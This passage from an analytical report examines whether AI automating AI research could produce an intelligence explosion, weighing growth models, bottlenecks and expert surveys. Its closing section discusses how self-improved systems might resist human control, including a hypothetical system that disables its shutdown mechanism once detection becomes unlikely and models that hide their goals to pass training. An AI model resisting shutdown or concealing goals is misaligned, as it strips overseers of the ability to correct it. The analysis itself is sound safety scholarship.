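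When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the larger workforce by itself multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.41, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.81. The combined factor is about 1.15, so the growth rate rises by 15% with every doubling, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.7 instead, the combined factor is 0.87 and r is 0.8. These two cases are the first and last columns of the table, so a moderate change in how fast ideas run out changes the result from infinity to 32.

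### How researchers estimate the returns

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but to know whether r is above 1 one only needs to know which is larger. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology as δL^λ A^(−β). For this rate to stay steady, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. Researchers can therefore look at a period of steady progress and compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort grew. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the loop would explode. If algorithms improved faster than the effort grew, λ/β is above 1, and so is r.

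Most of the literature calls this ratio the "returns to R&D". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that the returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. Some papers also write the ratio as r, which is confusing. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the ratio is about 1.7 but the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether growth is explosive, but using the ratio as the exponent would make the explosion look faster than the model implies.

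The best-known attempt to apply this method to AI software is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). They argued that once AI had fully automated AI R&D, the returns could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating even without more compute. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimated how large such an explosion might be. They write that both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

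The quality of those estimates is disputed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and says that the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. The method is also a problem, because it takes a ratio from a period in which research effort and efficiency both grew fairly steadily. Full automation might multiply research labour within months while the number of chips hardly changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research when growth is not steady among the things economists still have to measure, along with the role of research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying.

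Even good data might not settle the matter. Ord points out that these models are extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI capability are rough. If the best estimate of r were 1 ± 0.2, any of the outcomes in the table would be possible.

### The size and length of an explosion

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates how much progress an explosion would bring and how long it would take. The simulation begins when AI can do all of AI R&D. It assumes that software progress depends on research labour and on compute for experiments. The compute stays constant, while the labour grows in proportion to the level of the software.

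The results depend mainly on three numbers. The first is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves when full automation arrives. The second is the returns to research, which determine whether the pace then rises or falls. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden put this at 6 to 16 factors of ten, which they count as 6 to 16 years' worth of progress because the effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year.

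Davidson and Houlden were unsure of all three numbers, so they gave each a range, with a probability distribution that makes a value between 2 and 4 as likely as one between 4 and 8. They then drew values at random many times and counted how often each outcome occurred. Rounded to one significant figure, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives these probabilities:

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
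|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress within four months would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, and its probability in the model is about 40%. The figures all assume that AI has already fully automated AI R&D, so they leave out the chance that this does not happen soon or at all. They also depend on the ranges the authors chose. The authors say that their estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits involves a fair amount of guesswork and remains massively uncertain. That estimate affects the lower row most directly, because ten years of progress is impossible if software can improve by only eight factors of ten.

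The initial speed-up from full automation could fit years of AI progress into months even if the returns (r) were below 1. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, three years' worth of progress would take a little under four months. With r below 1, the pace would fall, but the first few months might still bring several years of ordinary progress. Even if r were slightly above 1, the explosion could be small, because software might reach its limits before progress accelerated much.

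Software is also only one of the fields that feed into AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, in which discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Under the model's equations, growth is explosive only if these two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

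Software and hardware can grow explosively together even if neither would do so alone. In an invented example, software improves at a rate of (software)^0.5 × (hardware)^0.7 and hardware at a rate of (hardware)^0.5 × (software)^0.7, with both starting at 1. If hardware never improves, software grows with an exponent of 0.5 and reaches only about 12 after five years. If both improve, they stay equal, so each grows with an exponent of 0.5 + 0.7, or 1.2, and becomes infinite after five years. Someone who looked only at software's own exponent, which is below 1, would wrongly rule out an explosion.

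Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough. The result is conditional in the same way as the earlier ones, because it starts from fully automated software research. METR found in October 2026 that people were still central to the work at Anthropic.

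### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, anything that grows faster than exponentially also becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this is a result of the form of the equation and does not hold in general. His example is:

dA/dt = A log A

The factor log A rises without limit, so A's percentage growth rate keeps increasing and A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But log A rises so slowly that A remains finite on every future date. If A starts at e (about 2.7) and time runs in years, A is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three.

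Ord tests any such equation by adding up the time AI needs for each small gain, beginning at its starting level. If the total stays below some limit however high A climbs, there is a singularity. For A log A, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, but squaring the logarithm keeps the total finite and produces one.

An equation like A log A could describe a real process. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows because they can use one another's results. If this benefit rises with the logarithm of A, their total research speed is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor most closely associated with the singularity, preferred this form for much the same reason, and because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord still considers it a narrow case, since such a weak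 benefit could easily be cancelled by duplicated effort or by new ideas becoming harder to find.

A rising growth rate is therefore not evidence of a coming singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but A would never become infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on what happens at levels AI has not yet reached. He still considers returns above 1 to be some evidence for a singularity.

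### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain speeds up research immediately. But developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and argues that earlier work neglected it.

If improvement happens in rounds and the generation time stays above some minimum, no rate of improvement per round can produce a singularity. With r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, the continuous equation gives a singularity after one year. If instead each round takes a year and adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, and 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after every round, and only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period.

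Ord proves that growth in rounds leads to a singularity only if the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains add up to more than any finite amount. The gains do not have to grow, since adding 1 to A in every round is enough if the rounds shorten this fast. If they do not, no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity.

Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The next three take 4.5, about 3.4 and about 2.5 months. All the times add up to 6/(1 − 0.75), or 24 months, so infinitely many generations would be complete within two years. If the generations instead took 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and so on (6 divided by the number of the generation), the times would still approach zero, but their sum would have no limit and there would be no singularity.

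Now add a floor of one month to the first series. The seventh generation takes just over a month, the eighth would take less, and from then on every generation takes exactly one month. The sum no longer has a limit. If each generation doubles A, growth begins at a factor of 4 a year, speeds up for 21 months and then settles at a factor of about 4,000 a year. This is exponential growth, and after 24 months A is about 1,000 times its starting value instead of infinite. (If each generation added a fixed amount to A, growth would settle into a straight line.)

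The usual statistical measure, doubling time, can hide this difference. Suppose that every round takes a month, and that the first multiplies A by 2, the second by 4 and the third by 16. The doubling time falls from a month to two weeks and then to one week, so it seems set to reach zero on a fixed date. But there can be no singularity, because each round still takes a month. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

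In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which each generation of computers takes less time to develop than the last. He supposed that computers doubled in speed every two years, and that AI running on them did the research needed for the next doubling. Each doubling in speed would halve the research time, so the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and would all be complete within four years. But factories also need time to produce new chips, and faster thinking does not remove that delay.

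Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The self-improvement loops that could contribute differ greatly in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If the model stayed the same, the gains from rewriting the scaffold would probably soon run out.

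Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. At first, human research drives exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. If so, a model with a singularity could fit the second phase well and still be wrong about what follows.

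### Efficiency, intelligence and control

In the software model, a rise in A lets the same chips do more research, as if a company had hired more staff of the same ability. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says that researchers have yet to model an intelligence explosion properly. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, not just cheaper to run.

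However, more efficiency might not make AI better in every field. Much recent progress comes from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, so even unlimited efficiency could leave AI below human level at some kinds of work.

Intelligence is difficult to model directly because it has no agreed scale. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, which gives r = 0. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially, which gives r = 1. An estimate of r therefore means little unless we know what A measures. Switching to a logarithm cannot remove a singularity, however, because when a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too.

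Some quantities could even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If A is the average time that a system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, could also become infinite. That would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses, but the system might still be slow to learn or lack creativity.

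Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years, but this is not a forecast, because nobody expects AI's research ability to become literally infinite. Growth could slow before then if, for example, each new generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop.

The equations also contain no term for what AI systems pursue, whose instructions they follow or whether anyone can switch them off. They would give the same growth for obedient and rebellious systems with the same compute, efficiency and r. But the speed of growth affects how much time people have to react, and Ord thinks that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

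## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and ceilings

Many critics of the intelligence explosion accept that AI can speed up AI research. They doubt step 3 of the chain, that the speed-up would keep compounding for long enough for AI to far exceed human ability. They often criticize the philosopher David Chalmers's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

Chalmers argued that people will build AI as intelligent as they are, that this AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that the more intelligent AI will lead to superintelligence. He allowed that a disaster or a deliberate halt could interrupt the sequence. He defined superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which responds to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers described a process in which each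 generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

The last premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent system is always better at designing intelligent systems by the same proportion. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If it is also 10% better at design, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 25 such generations intelligence has grown more than tenfold. But if each gain is only nine tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never passes 2.7 times its starting level.

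Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right and leave the thesis with little support, though they do not show that it is false. Recent economic models try to measure the returns to research instead of assuming proportionality.

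### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad considers the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim, which starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. In the version he criticises, intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until AI is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Rapid growth also tends to end. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion.

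*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, replies that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change safety-relevant abilities in a short time.

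This reply narrows the dispute without refuting Thorstad. An intelligence explosion, as defined here, only has to compress years of AI progress into months. It need not produce a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence therefore applies most strongly to claims of very large explosions.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors per chip about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because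 the difficulty lies in the subject rather than in the people who study it.

The economic models of self-improvement already include this effect, and progress in them can still accelerate if AI labour grows fast enough. The chip figures show how this could happen. In those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times the research effort, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors, so the returns to research (the ratio from the previous section) were about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If transistors had done the research, in proportion to their number, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. But people did most of it, and they also needed new factories and machines. The example shows that falling research productivity does not by itself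 rule out an explosion in AI, but the example is not evidence that one will happen.

The reply assumes that running more copies of an AI is like hiring more researchers. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* disputed this, because copies share the same blind spots while each new person brings different training and ideas. The co-author answered that a company that keeps hiring eventually has to take weaker candidates, whereas it could copy its best researcher without limit. Both points are plausible. If copies duplicate one another's work more than people do, λ is lower in Jones's equation, and growth is less likely to be explosive. The paper's evidence on returns is also inconclusive. One estimate that it cites has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values on both sides of 1. (The draft gave the lower end as 0.082 by mistake.)

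Others see diminishing returns in AI already. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is weak evidence because scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. It also predates the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026.

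### Bottlenecks and physical limits

An algorithm cannot run faster than its slowest part allows. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which only nine tenths of the work can be sped up, so the whole can become at most ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion. His example supports a weaker conclusion. A bottleneck of this size rules out endless acceleration but allows a large jump, since research at ten times its old pace would produce three years of progress in less than four months. The larger bottleneck in the earlier 100-day example would allow only a small jump.

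Waiting for experiments is a likely bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models intelligence as the ability to choose which idea to test next. If one idea in ten works, an agent that spots the best idea 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds in 91% of its tests. An agent that spots it 10% of the time succeeds in 19%. Because each test takes both agents equally long, the better agent advances 4.8 times as fast. It could not advance more than nine times as fast even if good ideas were extremely rare.

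In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, but only 9.4 when they were fast and digital. AI research is mostly digital, so this objection is weaker there than in medicine or materials science. But a large training run can still take months, and having a smarter researcher does not make the chips run faster.

Physics and cost also limit improvements in chips. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser chips are hard to keep cool and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. However, companies can also increase computing power by buying more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Buying chips also has limits, such as money, electricity and local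 opposition. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Software also has ceilings. If the low-level programs that run an AI's calculations already use 50% of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double the speed of those calculations. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. Nobody doubts that a ceiling exists, but estimates of its height are largely guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledged about their own.

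Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

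The strength of this objection depends on how progress is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as the previous section explained, so a linear rise in rating can reflect exponential growth in playing strength. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much more research a better AI makes possible. If every extra point on a test raised research output by 15%, a steady climb in points would produce exponential growth in research.

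### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred while the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as much compute for testing ideas. They could partly make up for this by designing experiments more carefully, or by trying ideas on small models and extrapolating to large ones, but they would eventually have to test whether an idea works at full size.

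Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input holds back the total. If both inputs have equal weight, a standard formula for research effort is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

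K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used. The table shows F as L grows with K fixed at 1. Its last column gives the condition for explosive growth with fixed compute, with λ and β defined as in the previous section.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Condition for an explosion |
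|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | β below 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | λ/2 above β |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | λ above β |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI advances. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then already cause an explosion.

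Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so if compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have used far more compute per researcher. The estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the relative price of compute was associated with about 2.58% more compute per researcher. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

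Their second model gave the opposite result, an estimated σ of −0.10. It counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since a result from a tiny model may not carry over. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

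The estimates conflict because the first model uses the price of compute, which fell, while the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first model, they bought much more compute as it became cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labour are substitutes. In the second, they spent more on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they could not replace them with labour.

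The data are not good enough to tell which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about research compute, on which both estimates depend.

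Even a low σ would not make the bottleneck permanent. If researchers could learn as much from models a thousandth of the usual size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to learn from smaller models stays constant, but AI might become better at it than people are.

Training compute may also be a constraint. Many recent algorithmic improvements work best in very large training runs, so their benefits could stop growing if companies stopped adding chips. But researchers may have looked for such improvements because they expected more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

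### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The most direct attempt to test step 3 against current data is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any increase in human labour or compute. In their model, it occurs when the product of three quantities is above 1:

- the returns to research
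- the rise in research effort from each gain in AI capabilities
- the rise in capabilities from each gain in algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the effect of efficiency on capabilities at 6.5. To meet the condition, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models alone would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

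The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI's contribution rose from nothing to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff later reported, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They concluded that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

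Later evidence bears on the 9% figure. At 15% per point, 16 points would have given a roughly ninefold uplift, and in polls in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about twelvefold. This does not show that the company has passed the threshold, because the staff were using a more capable model, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points. METR also regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and labour is only one part of research effort.

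The returns to research may also have changed. When the paper came out, there were no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI agents. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. If research effort is now growing faster than the paper assumed, the returns are lower and the loop is weaker. But METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, without faster growth in training compute. This suggests that algorithms are also improving faster, which would raise the returns.

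The conclusion is very sensitive to the speed of algorithmic progress. The paper uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but it also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

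Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that the answer depends mainly on efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of compute on the tasks it can do. He separates this from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, because he objects to earlier models that treat researchers as interchangeable. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

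An explosion requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover a growing number of tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1. The efficiency estimate is only just above that threshold, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could easily be below 1.

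When Tadepalli repeatedly drew the uncertain quantities at random, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. The share rose from zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's figures, the 49% does not assume that AI has already automated all AI research. It leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely. It also relies on METR's time-horizon chart for capability growth, so Naam's objections to that chart apply here.

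### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over AI research. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

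The two groups may disagree because they see different evidence. People inside the companies use models and data that academics do not have, and 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best research systems for themselves. But people who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies, and employees have a financial interest in it. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. The sample was also small, and Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through professional contacts and recommendations, so its proportions are weak evidence about the whole field.

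The definition given to participants described exponential growth that eventually needs no human intervention, but it did not require years of progress to fit into months. A researcher could therefore say in the interview that they expected an "intelligence explosion" and still reject the faster kind discussed here.

### Fizzle, bounded jump or sustained explosion

In a fizzle, AI speeds up research for a while, but progress then slows unless companies keep adding chips and people. The NanoGPT experiment showed this pattern on a small scale. AI agents found cheap improvements early and gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

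A bounded jump would bring years of progress within months and then run into a bottleneck or a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of training a model much more than with others. If two parts each use half of the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, training becomes about twice as efficient, but further work on that part achieves almost nothing. A much larger jump is possible if AI can improve nearly every part.

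In a sustained explosion, progress keeps accelerating over many generations until AI is far more capable than people. This would require that AI keeps taking over the remaining human tasks, that efficiency rises faster than ideas get harder to find, and that a shortage of experiments doesn't hold back progress. Ord showed that it would not require a mathematical singularity.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against a sustained explosion, because even a modest bottleneck matters more the longer growth has to continue. They are much weaker against a bounded jump, which could still compress years of progress into months. A sustained explosion and a bounded jump might be impossible to tell apart at first, since the bottleneck that ends the jump may have no visible effect in its early months.

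## Whether self-improved systems would escape or resist human control

A system can be far better than people at research and still do what they ask. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, and anyone can still switch them off. Step 4 of the chain therefore needs an assumption that is not part of the growth models. That assumption might be that AI systems will come to pursue something that human control would interfere with, or that people will hand decisions to AI and later be unable to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that controlling resources might help a system reach another objective, but they write that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

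### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend towards the same basic drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many systems would have reason to adopt them. His orthogonality thesis is that any level of ability is compatible with any set of goals.

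In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) explains why an AI might resist human control, using Bostrom's example of a factory owner who tells a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible. If the owner later tries to unplug it, the AI has a reason to stop him even if it hates no one and places no value on its own survival, because it can't make paper clips once it is off. It also has a reason to seize metal and energy that people need.

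Greater ability could change what a system does even if its goal stays the same. In an invented example, a system's only goal is to finish a task, and there is a 10% chance that people will shut it down first. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of finishing. If it disables the shutdown mechanism, it finishes unless people notice and stop it. When people notice and stop 30% of such attempts, resisting gives it a 70% chance of finishing, so complying serves its goal better. If it becomes capable enough that they catch only 5%, resisting gives it a 95% chance and becomes the better option.

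An intelligence explosion could therefore make systems dangerous without altering their goals, and a weak system's good behaviour is limited evidence of how a strong one would behave. But the example assumes a system that cares about a single outcome and always takes the best route to it. Fenwick and Qureshi, writing for 80,000 Hours, make a more cautious modern version of the argument. They see a "concerning chance" that AI systems will develop dangerous long-term goals, and say such systems may then seek power and undermine safeguards to pursue them.

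### Useful actions that a system never takes

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that an action can be useful for a system's goal without the system ever taking it. Usefulness is a good guide to what a utility maximiser will do, because it always does whatever it expects to bring about the most of what it values. Real systems only approximate this. They may push towards an outcome in many situations without looking for every new way to achieve it, and Grace calls the least consistent of them "weak pseudo-agents". An AI that runs a supermarket chain might plan and forecast like an able executive but never consider manipulating its customers' brains, because training gave it the habits of someone running a business. Even a utility maximiser may have little reason to seek power if its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future.

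Grace also argues that customers who cannot specify exactly what they want have reason to avoid a system that pursues its instructions to extremes, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules. She expects companies to build somewhat more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because other people bear some of the side effects, but she sees no reason to expect extremely goal-directed ones.

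Grace's logical point is right, so instrumental convergence alone cannot establish step 4. How reassuring this is depends on what companies build. When she wrote, she could imagine demand being mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turned an input into an output without trying to change anything in the world. Companies have since built agents that work unaided for hours, and they train these agents by rewarding them for getting past obstacles. This favours persistence and new strategies, which weak pseudo-agents lack. Nobody has measured how close such training brings a system to a utility maximiser, or how close would be dangerous.

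### Which goals training produces

A determined maximiser might still be harmless if its goals were close enough to human ones. Grace points out that people have different values and mostly coexist anyway, so an AI need not match anyone's values perfectly. Neural networks have learned human faces so well that the ones they generate almost never lack a nose. If AI learned human values as accurately, Grace thinks, the remaining error might not matter. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals, since its real goals could be almost anything.

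Goals are harder to check than generated faces. Anyone can see whether a face is missing its nose, but developers see only an AI's behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, half of which were now useless, before it opened the last chest.

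Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that developers cannot simply correct such a mistake. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace unwanted behaviour to a line of code and change it, but a neural network has trillions of adjusted numbers instead, and no single line contains the fault. Testing is also limited. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a model would get the same score whether it sincerely wants to help, cheats whenever cheating earns approval, or follows the rules to gain trust while concealing goals of its own.

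These arguments show that training could produce the wrong goals, but not how often it does. Experiments give mixed results. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became harmful on unrelated subjects too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it advised a bored user to try random expired medications. Some safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, speculated that this was good news, because if one bad habit can spread through a model's whole character, a few good examples might too, and developers would not have to teach every virtue separately.

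Confidence in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) rose in early 2026. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) reported that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Both articles predate the July attack on Hugging Face.

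### Christiano's argument from training

Christiano devoted the first of his November 2026 lectures to why AI might try to take over. His argument starts from what developers reward, so it does not depend on the goals that AI systems in general might have.

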